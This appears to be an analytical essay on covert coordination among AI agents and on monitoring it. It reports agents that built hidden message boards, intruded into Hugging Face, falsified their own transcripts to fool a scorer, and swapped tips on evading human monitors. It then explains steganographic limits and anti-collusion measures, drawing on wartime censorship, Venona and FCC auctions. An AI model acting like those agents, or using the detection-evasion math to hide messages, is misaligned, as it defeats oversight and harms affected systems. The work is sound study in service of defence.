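It is unclear how so many separate agents came to use the same obscure wiki. They may have tried many sites, some of which worked, and later agents came across what earlier ones had left there. This is more likely than each agent choosing the wiki independently, because hardly anyone would think of it first. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the agents had "tried a variety of venues", and researchers soon found their posts on 12 more websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers still finding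 new ones.

Von Arx and her co-authors think the wiki agents were probably a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face, though both groups had a habit of starting page names or messages with the letter Z. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, thinks the prefix on the July board came from the wiki. Wijk and colleagues, who published before the wiki posts were discovered, suggested that the July board's founder might have copied the prefix from a name it had just seen. If Mowshowitz is right, the habit may have passed from one group to the other through training, but nobody has shown this.

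### Who noticed, and how long it took

| What happened | Began | Who noticed first | How | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First internal board | 12 May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using the board | About 14 days | OpenAI |
| Wiki posts | 24 May | The wiki's administrator | Was deleting pages by 19 June | At most 26 days | collusion.wiki |
| July board | 8 July | OpenAI's security staff | Alert about unusual account activity on 19 July | 11 days | OpenAI |
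| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | Found the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July | At most two days | Wijk and colleagues |

Hugging Face noticed the July attack well before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. ElcomSoft recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it or who was running it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Its staff linked the intrusion to the agents on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. The public learned about the wiki 103 days after the first post.

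OpenAI staff had seen warning signs before 8 July. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the shared service as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents generated so much traffic that the service went down, and investigators found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders still did not realize that the board existed or understand why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July.

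If OpenAI staff made the visits to the wiki on 21 June, the company had evidence of two separate sets of message boards before the July attack. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI knew about the wiki while making its decisions, and that disclosure of such events should be mandatory.

OpenAI has since deployed monitoring of its models' reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. However, OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, and the people who received the June alarm let the run continue. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule may matter as much as the monitoring.

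### Left where nobody was looking

The agents did little to disguise their messages. On the July board, they named their tasks, asked each other for help and chose a prefix that put their messages at the top of the list. One agent called the service "a covert mailbox among agents", but all its contents were visible to anyone who opened it. Most of the raw entries were encoded fragments of files, which the agents had split up because each entry had a size limit. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them. Anyone with a web browser could read the posts on the wiki.

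The boards were covert channels even though they involved no steganography. As with a dead drop, some agents read notes from others whose runs had already ended, but the agents had agreed on nothing in advance. Those in July found the board because they were stuck in the same environment with the same few tools, and the messages lay in plain view, like notices on a board in a corridor that the management never uses.

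The agents also lacked the caution of Tolkachev and the CIA. They sent thousands of messages a day and had already crashed the service once. Someone looking at the board would have seen immediately that something was wrong, although the investigators found many messages hard to interpret without knowing what the agents had been doing.

The wiki provides more evidence of resistance. When the administrator began deleting pages, one agent made a backup designed to survive longer than the rest. Others impersonated the site's moderators, and Nolan reports that agents exchanged tips for hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Most of these were attempts to keep a channel open after someone had found it. The researchers could read only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, so the motives are uncertain.

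Both cases show that agents can coordinate on a large scale without disguising their messages if nobody checks the places where they can write. Neither case tested whether a monitor could spot a well-disguised message.

### What the investigators could see

OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues in but limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost everything they read dates from 7 July or later. This excluded the boards that agents had used in training since May, as well as the week after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

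Wijk and colleagues also had no access to the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They could study what the agents had done, but could not run the model again to test, for example, whether it would have behaved differently if it had expected a person to read the board. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.

The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the readers had lied to them. An early scan for deception missed the falsified transcripts, which were discovered only on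 the third visit.

David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge some pressure of this kind. They stand by their findings, but their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. Their record is nearly complete for the permitted dates. They sampled 100 messages from the board and traced 93 to the exact point in a transcript where an agent wrote them, and six more to a likely author.

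### Whom the agents tried to deceive

Some agents tried to deceive a monitor. At least 20% of those studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot. They found no sign that any agent had managed to rewrite earlier entries by 13 July. Whenever an agent explained why it wanted to alter its transcript, the reason was to fool the automated scorer.

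OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This seems to conflict with the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators. The graders and monitors may use a different record, or OpenAI may have been describing only the training and test runs it had reviewed itself. Either way, some of the agents had altered the record the outside investigators relied on.

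The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a check was blocking their next step. They reasoned about hiding from people only rarely and weakly. The clearest examples involved Hugging Face, where agents attached bland, misleading descriptions to malicious changes. OpenAI also reports little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

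The agents' visible reasoning supports this interpretation. They described their cheating plainly in it, and a scan of the transcripts found no agent planning to distort its reasoning to fool the scorer. But they may have been open only because they thought nobody would look. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

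The July agents' scores did not depend on fooling a human, so they had little reason to try. Their openness is therefore weak evidence about how agents would behave if they expected people to read everything.

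## Monitors that read messages

OpenAI's agents may have written openly because they didn't expect anyone to read their messages. Anyone who mailed a letter abroad from the United States during the Second World War had to expect that someone would read it on the way, so spies disguised what they wrote. Their letters are a good test of how much a monitor can find by reading.

### A million letters a day

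Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American officers began opening mail that crossed the border, and a new Office of Censorship soon took over the work. *The war on words* (McDaniel, 1972) describes the office using its official report and the recollections of former staff. The office employed 14,462 people at its peak in February 1943. More than 10,000 people worked in postal censorship, and over a million letters a day passed through their stations. Even if they had all only read letters, each would have had about 100 a day, or less than five minutes per letter.

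The censors did not read everything. Before opening an envelope, they checked its addresses against a watch list of 75,000 to 100,000 names. They also looked for distinctive handwriting, since a spy could easily change the return address. Most examiners had little more than a week's training. British censors also examined only a sample of the mail, which reached each examiner in bundles of twelve, according to British Online Archives' *Censorship Policy and Practice during the Second World War*.

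In February 1942 American censors stopped a letter from New York to a suspicious address in Bilbao, Spain, and found a message in invisible ink. In this case the address was more useful than anything an examiner could have read in the visible text. Over the next two months the censors caught more letters from the same writer, who used two false names. The FBI compared the handwriting with baggage declarations by passengers arriving from Portugal and matched it to Ernest Lehmitz, who ran a boarding house for sailors on Staten Island. Agents watched him for over a year before arresting him in June 1943.

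Open codes, which give ordinary words or numbers a prearranged meaning, were harder to find. An examiner could seldom tell whether a chess move, a student's grades, a knitting pattern or a small child's scribble was one. The office banned all such items from international mail.

Invisible ink also produced false alarms. Boys of about ten used fruit juice or vinegar to write secret messages to fellow club members. Spies used the same materials and often had to print in large, simple letters, so the censors could not tell their messages from the boys'. FBI agents explained to parents why their sons had to stop.

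The underlying difficulty was that the base rate, the share of wrongdoers in the group being screened, was low. If ten of a day's million letters came from spies, a test that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent letters would produce about 1,000 false alarms and catch at most ten spy letters.

Nobody can say what share of spies' letters the censors caught, because the ones they missed usually left no trace. Pierce (1945), in a memo about three years of intercepted agents' mail, noted that recognising such letters involved many factors besides chemical tests for secret writing. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* lists an unpublished nine-volume history of the censorship office's work against spies, but any count in it could include only letters that somebody eventually found. One famous exception is a case in which letters that had got past the censors came back.

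### Velvalee Dickinson's dolls

Velvalee Dickinson owned a doll shop in New York. In the first half of 1942 she sent five letters to Buenos Aires, describing damaged American warships as dolls in need of repair. She forged her customers' signatures on them.

According to the FBI's *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman*, censors flagged one of the letters in February 1942 because its contents were odd. The supposed writer, a woman in Portland, Oregon, said she had left three "Old English dolls" at a "wonderful doll hospital" and mentioned fish nets and balloons. FBI cryptographers concluded that the dolls probably stood for three warships in a shipyard, and that the fish nets meant nets keeping submarines out of West Coast ports.

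The other four letters reached Argentina and came back marked "Address Unknown". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Spy in the Doll Shop*, the Japanese had stopped using the address without Dickinson's knowledge. The post office returned the letters to the women whose names were on the envelopes, who gave them to the FBI. The women said the signatures resembled their own and the details about their lives were correct, but that they had not written the letters.

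Several people suspected Dickinson, including a woman in Colorado Springs who had paid her late for some dolls and thought she resented it. The FBI matched one letter to Dickinson's typewriter, using her old correspondence with a customer, and traced the other four to machines in hotels where she had stayed. It also traced some of her $100 bills to Japanese officials. Agents arrested her in January 1944, 23 months after the censors had stopped the first letter. She pleaded guilty to breaking the censorship law and received ten years in prison.

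Reading the letters did help once the FBI had all five. In one, Dickinson wrote that a Mr. Shaw had been ill but would soon be back at work. The destroyer *Shaw*, which had lost its bow at Pearl Harbor, was then nearly ready to rejoin the fleet. Another letter described a Siamese temple dancer "tore in the middle" and now mended. She wrote it a few days after the aircraft carrier *Saratoga* had left Puget Sound. After her plea, she confirmed that the dolls stood for types of ship. The investigators could work out what the writer was reporting from the text, but they learned who she was from her customers.

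The returned letters give a rare, accidental count of what mail censors missed. By the FBI's account, the censors noticed one of the five letters. One miss is especially awkward for them because Dickinson wrote the letter in May, three months after they had flagged another to the same person. The FBI apparently first saw the May letter in August, when the Portland woman handed it in, which suggests that the censors had not deliberately let it through to avoid alarming Dickinson.

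Other accounts give the censors even less credit. In McDaniel's, the case began when a Seattle woman took a returned letter to the FBI in January 1942, and the censors then watched the Buenos Aires address and intercepted more letters. *The doll spy Velvalee Dickinson*, a post on a blog about the history of codes, also says the censors suspected nothing until letters were returned. But the FBI's *The Case of the Treasonous Dolls* (2004) says all five letters were returned to sender, including the one the censors had intercepted.

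The longer FBI history is probably the most reliable account. McDaniel's date leaves very little time for a letter to reach Argentina and return, and the blog post wrongly puts the arrest in 1942. But if the accounts less flattering to the censors are right, the censors spotted none of the letters until someone else alerted them to the address.

### Why reading has a ceiling

Few collectors would put "Distroyed YOUR" in the middle of a letter about dolls, as Dickinson did. A more careful spy would write letters that looked more like other collectors' letters, and in 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin showed how to measure the advantage this gives.

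Suppose we know how often innocent people write each possible message *x*, which we can call P(*x*), and how often people using a code write it, Q(*x*). The relative entropy between the two is

ε = Σ P(*x*) log₂ [P(*x*) / Q(*x*)],

where the sum covers every message that innocent people might write. If both groups write in exactly the same way, ε is zero bits. It grows as their messages become easier to tell apart.

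A monitor that sorts messages into innocent and coded can raise a false alarm on an innocent message or miss a coded one. Cachin's result implies that a monitor with no false alarms must miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the coded messages. With ε = 0.1 bits, it misses at least 93% of them.

A simple example shows where the number comes from. Suppose 7% of a spy's letters contain a phrase that no innocent person would write, and the other 93% are distributed exactly like innocent mail. A monitor can catch the 7% without falsely accusing anyone, but it can't tell the rest from innocent mail. The spy writes each innocent-looking letter 0.93 times as often as innocent people do, so P(*x*)/Q(*x*) is 1/0.93 for every such letter, and ε is about 0.1 bits.

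With the same ε, even a monitor that is allowed to wrongly flag 1% of innocent letters can catch at most about 10% of the coded ones. For the wartime censors, that 1% would have meant wrongly flagging roughly 10,000 letters a day.

The limit applies to any reader, however capable. An AI model could easily read the mail that occupied 10,000 people, and it would notice many things they missed. But it could not reliably tell coded messages from innocent ones if the two were distributed almost exactly alike.

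The most important assumption is that the sender and receiver share a secret, such as a codebook or a key, that the monitor does not have. A monitor that had the secret could decode each message and check whether the result made sense. Without the secret, the monitor has to allow for every secret the pair might be using, and a choice between two equally natural wordings looks random. Cachin also assumed a passive monitor that judges only the messages themselves, without knowing who wrote to whom or what the receiver did next. The sender also needs a settled pattern of innocent messages to imitate.

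Cachin's result requires a shared secret, which AI agents may have trouble obtaining. A convention that they share only through training does not qualify, because their developer can run the same model, though finding the convention could still be very hard. If the agents agreed on a code in plain messages, the agreement would be in the log. Cryptographic methods exist for agreeing on a secret in front of an eavesdropper, but a channel that relied on them would no longer be low-tech.

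### The cost of using a code often

Relative entropy adds up. If each coded letter contributes 0.1 bits and the letters are independent of one another, ten letters contribute one bit. The guaranteed protection then shrinks quickly:

| Coded letters in the series | Total ε | Lowest possible chance that a monitor with no false alarms misses the whole series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 bits | 93% |
| 10 | 1 bit | 50% |
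| 50 | 5 bits | 3% |
| 100 | 10 bits | 0.1% |

These figures are the best a monitor could achieve, and a real one may do much worse. But the mathematics no longer guarantees protection from detection for a sender who writes a hundred such letters.

Senders can compensate by signalling less often as the traffic grows. Suppose innocent people end half their letters with "Yours truly", and a spy ring ends some extra letters that way as a signal. Among 10,000 innocent letters, about 5,000 will have that ending, typically give or take 50, so the ring can hide about 50 extra. Among a million letters, the typical variation is about 500, so the ring can hide about 500 extra, only ten times as many in a hundred times the traffic. If the ring kept to its old rate of one letter in 200, it would add 5,000, and anyone who counted the endings would notice at once.

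The square-root law of steganography states that the amount an imperfect code can hide safely grows with the square root of the traffic. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves this for traffic in which the probability of each item depends only on the one before it, assuming that the sender's changes are independent of one another. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, regards the law as a robust rule of thumb well beyond the conditions of any one proof.

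The law does not apply to a perfect code, which leaves the pattern of innocent traffic unchanged and can carry a payload that grows in proportion to the traffic. The 2009 paper argues that nobody is likely to build one for complicated material such as digital media, because neither the sender nor the monitor knows exactly what innocent material looks like. Text from a language model may be an exception, because the model calculates an exact probability for every possible next word, and a program with access to those probabilities could in principle match them. An agent that is just writing an email or a code comment does not have such a program available.

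The law helps a monitor only if it pools the messages it reads. A monitor that judges each transcript separately and keeps no record of it stays in the first row of the table, however many transcripts it sees. To reach the last row, it would have to compare thousands of messages from many agents. It would also need some idea of which features to count, because if it counts enough of them, a few will look suspicious by chance.

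The amount of information agents can safely hide grows with the square root of the number of messages, so it can still be useful when traffic is very heavy. If they could safely hide 50 bits in 10,000 messages, they could hide about 16,000 bits in a billion. That is two kilobytes, or roughly a page of text, which would be a poor way to smuggle out a model's weights but more than enough to convey a plan.

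### What Venona gained by keeping old telegrams

Repetition allowed American codebreakers to break a much stronger system than Dickinson's, the one that protected Soviet telegrams. The project to read these telegrams, most of them from the 1940s, was called Venona. The US Army had been collecting them since 1939 but had not studied them. According to the NSA's *Venona Story*, Gene Grabeel began work on them on 1 February 1943.

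*Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) includes an explanation of the Soviet cipher by Cecil Phillips, who helped break it. A clerk first used a codebook to turn each word or phrase into a four-digit number, then added random digits from a one-time pad, a set of pages that only the sender and receiver were supposed to have. If clerks never use a page twice, nobody can break the cipher. But for a few months in early 1942, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into different pads.

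To see why that mattered, suppose a clerk has to send 1234 and the page gives 5678. Adding digit by digit and dropping any tens, the clerk gets 6802. Another clerk uses a duplicate of the page to send 4321 and gets 9999. An eavesdropper who subtracts 6802 from 9999 digit by digit, without borrowing, gets 3197, the same result as subtracting 1234 from 4321 that way. The random digits have cancelled out, leaving a number that depends only on the two original messages, so an analyst can start looking for common words and phrases.

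Richard Hallock found signs of the duplicates in Soviet trade telegrams in the autumn of 1943. A year later his colleagues found that some KGB telegrams had been encrypted with the same pages as trade ones. They had no copy of the KGB's codebook, so the linguist Meredith Gardner reconstructed it. In December 1946 he broke into a two-year-old telegram that listed leading scientists on the American atomic bomb project.

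How much the Americans could read depended heavily on how often the Soviet clerks had used duplicated pages. They could read 1.8% of the telegrams that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1942, 15% of those from 1943 and 49% of those from 1944, but only 1.5% of those that the Washington office sent in 1945. When the project closed on 1 October 1980, after 37 years of work, it had produced about 3,000 translations, many of them partial.

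The KGB learned of the project from its own spies. William Weisband worked in the Russian section of the American codebreaking service from 1945 to 1950, and the British intelligence officer Kim Philby regularly received summaries of the translations. The warnings did little to protect the old telegrams. By the time the Soviets understood the mistake, their clerks had used most of the duplicate pages, and the Soviets could not, in the NSA's words, "get the messages back".

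Even a decoded telegram usually gave only a spy's cover name. The FBI made most of the American identifications by searching its files and investigating suspects. It identified the physicist Klaus Fuchs in the summer of 1949 and Julius Rosenberg, who appeared in the telegrams as ANTENNA and later LIBERAL, in 1950. The Americans never read any of the telegrams in real time. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

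### Storing and rereading agents' transcripts

The army could see that the Soviet telegrams were in cipher, so it knew what to keep. A developer does not know which of its agents' transcripts contain hidden messages. The safest course is to keep everything, which is far easier with text files than with a million paper letters a day.

With a complete archive, a developer can rerun the search whenever it has a better monitor or learns something new. If it discovers that two agents used a certain phrase as a signal, it can look for that phrase in every transcript from the past year. It can also pool transcripts that each looked harmless alone. Wijk and colleagues decoded most of the files they found on the July message board weeks after the agents posted them, although the agents had not tried to disguise those files.

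The agents must not be able to edit the archive, since some of those in July falsified entries in their own transcripts. A developer should also keep the model that wrote the transcripts. If a convention came from training, the model is the nearest thing to a codebook, and the developer can ask it what an odd phrase means. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model behind the July board.

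Rereading cannot undo what the agents have already done. The July agents broke into Hugging Face about three days after the first post on their board, so even a weekly review might have started too late. A nightly review could have caught the board in time, but some harmful actions take only minutes.

Time by itself also does not weaken a good code. Cachin's limit is the same for a letter that is an hour old and one that is 40 years old. The analysts of the 1940s made progress because they could find duplicated pages, and because the FBI had files and witnesses that helped identify the names. An archive of well-disguised messages without such mistakes might never be read.

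Agents may still behave differently if they expect their messages to be read later. The July agents believed a scorer would read their transcripts, and this kept them from simply submitting flags they had obtained the wrong way, which is some evidence that expecting a review deters agents. But many of them then tried to fool the scorer, so a developer that announces a review should expect some agents to try the same.

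### Which hidden messages a reader can catch

A reader who knows a little about the subject can catch a covert message without breaking a code, by noticing that the cover text is implausible. McDaniel describes an industrial diamond firm that wrote to a company in Sweden about a shipment of steel drills, with instructions to dip them in acid. A postal censor thought acid was too harsh for steel and recommended an investigation. The drills turned out to be hollow and full of diamonds, with bronze plugs that the acid would have dissolved.

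Dickinson's letters had a similar weakness, but hers came as much from the code she had agreed on with the Japanese as from careless writing. Referring to ships as dolls was clever for someone who sold dolls, but it forced her to describe torpedo damage and shipyard schedules in terms of toys, and the more she had to report, the stranger her letters became. If they had instead agreed on a few ordinary sentences, each standing for a fact she was likely to report, her letters would have been much harder to spot, though they would have told the Japanese less.

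AI agents are likely to make such mistakes if they have to invent a code during a task. They may choose wording that does not suit the work, or repeat a signal because they cannot tell whether the other agent understood it. A monitor that knows the task well and compares many transcripts has a reasonable chance of noticing these mistakes. It is much less likely to notice a short signal that both agents agreed on beforehand and rarely use. For example, the KGB could have listened to every call to Tolkachev's flat without learning that a wrong number asking for Valeriy meant a meeting in an hour.

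## Limiting what a channel can carry

A censor can remove a hidden signal without knowing whether a letter contains one. American censors could do this by replacing loose stamps enclosed in letters with their own. If a spy can choose among eight stamp designs of the same value, the choice can carry three bits, since 2³ = 8. After the swap, the recipient still has a usable stamp but can't tell which design the spy chose.

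Rewording applies the same idea to language. There are usually several ways to say something, and a censor who picks a different one removes any signal carried by the sender's choice of words. In the story of the telegram in which "dead" became "deceased", the recipient asked which word was right, which gave the sender a chance to repeat the signal. This suggests a weakness in rewording, though one anecdote can't show how often it worked.

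A censor cannot alter some messages without harm. Changing a move in a chess game played by post, for example, would ruin the game. A chess position typically allows about 30 legal moves, so each move could carry almost five bits of hidden information. The only way to remove this signal was to ban such games, as the American censorship office did.

Banning chess games did little harm to most people, but messages that a system needs in order to work, such as the bids in an auction, are harder to rewrite or ban.

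### Market numbers in the bids

From August 1996 to January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American airwaves, simultaneously auctioned 1,479 mobile phone licences, three in each of 493 local markets. In each round, companies could raise the bids on any licences they were eligible to buy, and the FCC then published who had bid what. The auction ended after 275 rounds, when nobody bid any more.

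In the FCC spectrum auctions, companies could save money by dividing up the markets instead of competing for them, but they needed a way to propose a division. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran into the millions, so a bidder could choose the last three digits almost for free. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how some bidders used those digits to name a market.

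For example, USWest and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. In round 59, USWest raised its bid on Rochester and also bid $313,378 in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid since round 24. From the last three digits, McLeod could tell that USWest was outbidding it in Waterloo because of Rochester. McLeod bid $345,000 to take Waterloo back, $58,000 more than its earlier bid, and tried once more for Rochester. In round 64, USWest bid $1,059,000 for Rochester and $62,378 in Marshalltown, another Iowa market where McLeod was ahead, and McLeod gave up on Rochester.

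The companies used the FCC's own list of market numbers as a code, so they did not need to meet to agree on one. The FCC also delivered the message when it published the bids.

Even with every bid on record, it was hard to tell which ones were signals. Some companies ended their bids in particular digits simply as a signature. In earlier auctions, GTE had used the digits that spell its name on a telephone keypad, and NorthCoast often ended its bids in 011. Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program to search all 23,157 bids for signs of retaliation. It flagged so many bids in rounds 10 to 40 that they looked for retaliation that didn't use digits only in later rounds. From round 40 on, it flagged 559 candidates, which they checked by hand. Using partly subjective criteria, they counted 37 bouts of signalling in the auction.

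Six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly. They won 476 licences, or about 40% of the spectrum by population covered. On two of the three blocks of spectrum, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. On the third block, which the FCC had reserved for smaller companies and where competition was stiffer, both groups paid about the same.

Cramton and Schwartz's evidence was circumstantial. They allow that the apparent signals may have been coincidences, and they make no claim about what any bidder intended. Sprint, which did not signal, also accounts for much of the difference in price. It paid $6.16 per person, while the other non-signalling bidders averaged $3.58. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, the estimated price is $3.06 for the signalling bidders, about 31% less than the $4.41 for the rest. The paper gives the discount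 as 36%, apparently because it measures the gap against the midpoint of the two prices, and as about 25% in its conclusion.

The effect looks much smaller if we consider only the licences that companies won after successful signals. By this measure, the FCC lost $12.3 million or $17.5 million, depending on the method, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. More than half of the loss came from a single licence in Seattle. Cramton and Schwartz think these figures are too low, because companies signalled where rivals were already pushing up the price, and because fear of retaliation may have kept prices low in markets where nobody had to retaliate. This is plausible, but the six companies may also have got better prices for reasons unrelated to signalling.

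### Fixed increments and anonymous bids

Starting with its sixteenth auction, the FCC had bidders choose from a menu of amounts instead of typing their own, so they could no longer pick the digits of a bid. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes menus of nine amounts in two large auctions, one in 2000–01 and one in 2006. The lowest option was the minimum acceptable bid, and the others were that amount multiplied by 1.1, 1.2 and so on.

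If bidders can freely choose the last three digits of a bid, the 1,000 possible endings can carry log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and add at most $999 to the price. A menu of nine bids can carry only log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and each step up the menu can add far more than $999. Suppose the highest bid so far is $1 million and the minimum next bid is $1.05 million. Each step adds $105,000, so the ninth option is $1.89 million. A bidder who used all nine options equally often would bid an average of $420,000 above the minimum, and would have to pay the full bid if nobody topped it. Naming one of 493 markets would take three such bids, because two allow only 81 combinations.

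| Auction | Choice of amount | Most it can carry per bid | Cost of using the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | Last three digits free | About 10 bits | At most $999 |
| 2000–01 and 2006 | Nine amounts | About 3.2 bits | 10% of the minimum bid per step |
| 2008 | One amount for most licences | 0 bits for those licences | No choice to use |

Bidders rarely used the menu to bid above the minimum. Bajari and Yeo found that 49% of bids exceeded the minimum in an auction of 1995–96, when bidders could type any amount. In the two auctions with nine options, only 1.1% and 1.5% of bids did. In 2008 only ten bids out of 36,418 exceeded the minimum, but this is weak evidence of bidders' intentions, because the rules offered only one amount for most licences.

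The menu did not limit which licences companies could bid on. With 1,479 licences to choose from, as in 1996–97, that choice alone could in theory carry more than 10 bits. Some companies in that auction had already signalled through their choice of licences, retaliating without any special digits. AT&T used digits once, early on, and then retaliated three times without them. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that the company had much to lose if it attracted the FCC's attention. They judged that signals succeeded in 12 of 23 cases with digits and 7 of 14 without, so the digits seem to have made little difference.

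Bajari and Yeo describe a clear example from a 2006 auction. T-Mobile had held the high bid for a licence covering Hawaii for about 60 rounds when a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile retook Hawaii and also bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had long been ahead. T-Mobile made no other bid on Columbia during the auction. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again.

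The FCC had considered hiding bidders' identities in that auction, but decided to do so only if competition looked weak, meaning that bidders were eligible to buy less than three times the spectrum on sale. They were eligible to buy 3.04 times as much, so the FCC continued to publish the names.

After each round of the 2008 auction, the FCC published only the highest bid on each licence, and it withheld the bidder's name until the auction ended. A company that was outbid on a licence could no longer easily tell whom to punish. The rule restricted communication between bidders, much as screens at the bridge table do between partners.

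By their strictest definition, Bajari and Yeo found 38 apparent bouts of retaliation in 2006 and 17 in 2008. Bidders placed more than twice as many bids in 2008, so the rate fell from about 23 to 5 per 10,000 bids. Some of the 17 were probably coincidences, because bidders in 2008 could not see whom they were bidding against. If all 17 were coincidences, the same rate per bid in 2006 would account for only about eight of that year's 38 bouts.

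This suggests that anonymity helped, but is far from proving it. Bajari and Yeo point out that the licences, the companies and the industry had also changed, and that bidders may have found less obvious ways to collude. Anonymity also had drawbacks for honest bidders. MetroPCS and others argued that it would hurt small companies, which needed to know who else was bidding so they could reassure their lenders about what a licence was worth. Cramton, writing on behalf of AT&T, told the FCC that anonymity would make the auction less efficient.

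### How much leakage to accept

When closing a channel completely is impractical, someone has to decide how much leakage to accept. The US Department of Defense (1985) did this in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for computers that handle secrets.

One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classed a channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeded 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it did not seem right to call a computer secure if it could leak secrets that fast. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, because many were built deeply into the systems and slowing them could slow the whole machine for legitimate users. The department also wanted systems, where possible, to be able to log the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators could find and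 deal with serious leaks.

One bit per second sounds tiny, but there are 86,400 seconds in a day, so it amounts to 10.8 kilobytes, or about five pages of text. The same limit can offer excellent protection to a large secret and almost none to a small one:

| What leaks | Approximate size | Time at 100 bits per second | Time at 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | A hundredth of a second | 1 second |
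| An encryption key | 256 bits | 3 seconds | 4 minutes |
| A page of text | 2 kilobytes | 3 minutes | 4 hours |
| The 6,000 pages that Hanssen handed over | 12 megabytes | 11 days | 3 years |
| The weights of a large AI model | 1 terabyte | 2,500 years | 250,000 years |

A limit also has to apply to the total traffic. The July message board limited the size of each entry, but OpenAI's agents still used it to share files too big for one entry. If a developer allowed each of 1,000 agents to leak one bit per second, the total would be ten times the rate the Department of Defense considered high.

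### Short messages

Capacity is a long-run average, so it can be very misleading about short messages. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, imagined a channel that slows down with each use. The first bit takes one tick, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is *n*/(2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick, which approaches zero as the message grows. The channel therefore has zero capacity by the standard definition, yet it can send four bits without error in 15 ticks. If a tick is one second, ten bits take about 17 minutes.

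Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposed that designers also set a limit for short messages, specifying how many bits may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. The paper *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information leaks from systems that fail only if information leaks fast enough.

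Reducing a channel's capacity can slow legitimate work. In one of Moskowitz and Kang's examples, an update to a database goes through only if every user approves it. A user with access to secrets can signal to the person who requested the update by approving it for a 0 and refusing it for a 1. The system can add noise by making users refuse at random. With 15 users and a 10% chance of a random refusal by each, their formulas imply that the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.15 bits per update. But an update then takes nearly five attempts on average, even when nobody is spying.

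Better design can sometimes avoid this drawback. A program with access to secrets may be able to leak them by varying how quickly it confirms incoming messages. Moskowitz and Kang described a device called the pump, which stores each message and sends the confirmation itself, after a random delay based on how quickly the program has responded recently. The sender still learns that the message has arrived, but can infer very little from one slow confirmation. The pump reduces the leak without slowing the system much if the two programs work at about the same speed.

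### Rewording what AI systems write

A model can rewrite another model's text far faster than a human censor could. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, tested whether such rewriting would remove hidden information. They were concerned that a model might hide steps of its reasoning in its choice of words, where a human reader would not notice them.

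Researchers built several schemes for hiding random strings of bits in a model's answers. A second model then reworded each answer while keeping its meaning, and the researchers measured how often they could still recover the hidden string. Under the right conditions, rewording limited even the best scheme to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

The conditions were fairly strict. The rewording model had to keep the answers useful but be too weak to read the hidden information and carry it over, so in most of the tests GPT-3.5 reworded text from the stronger GPT-4. Roger and Greenblatt did not test schemes that exploited the weaknesses of a particular rewording model, because they assumed that a developer would train that model last and could fix those weaknesses.

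The result is mainly of historical interest, since both models are far behind today's. According to Schroeder de Witt, later work has found that rewording is only a partial defence and can make the text noticeably less useful.

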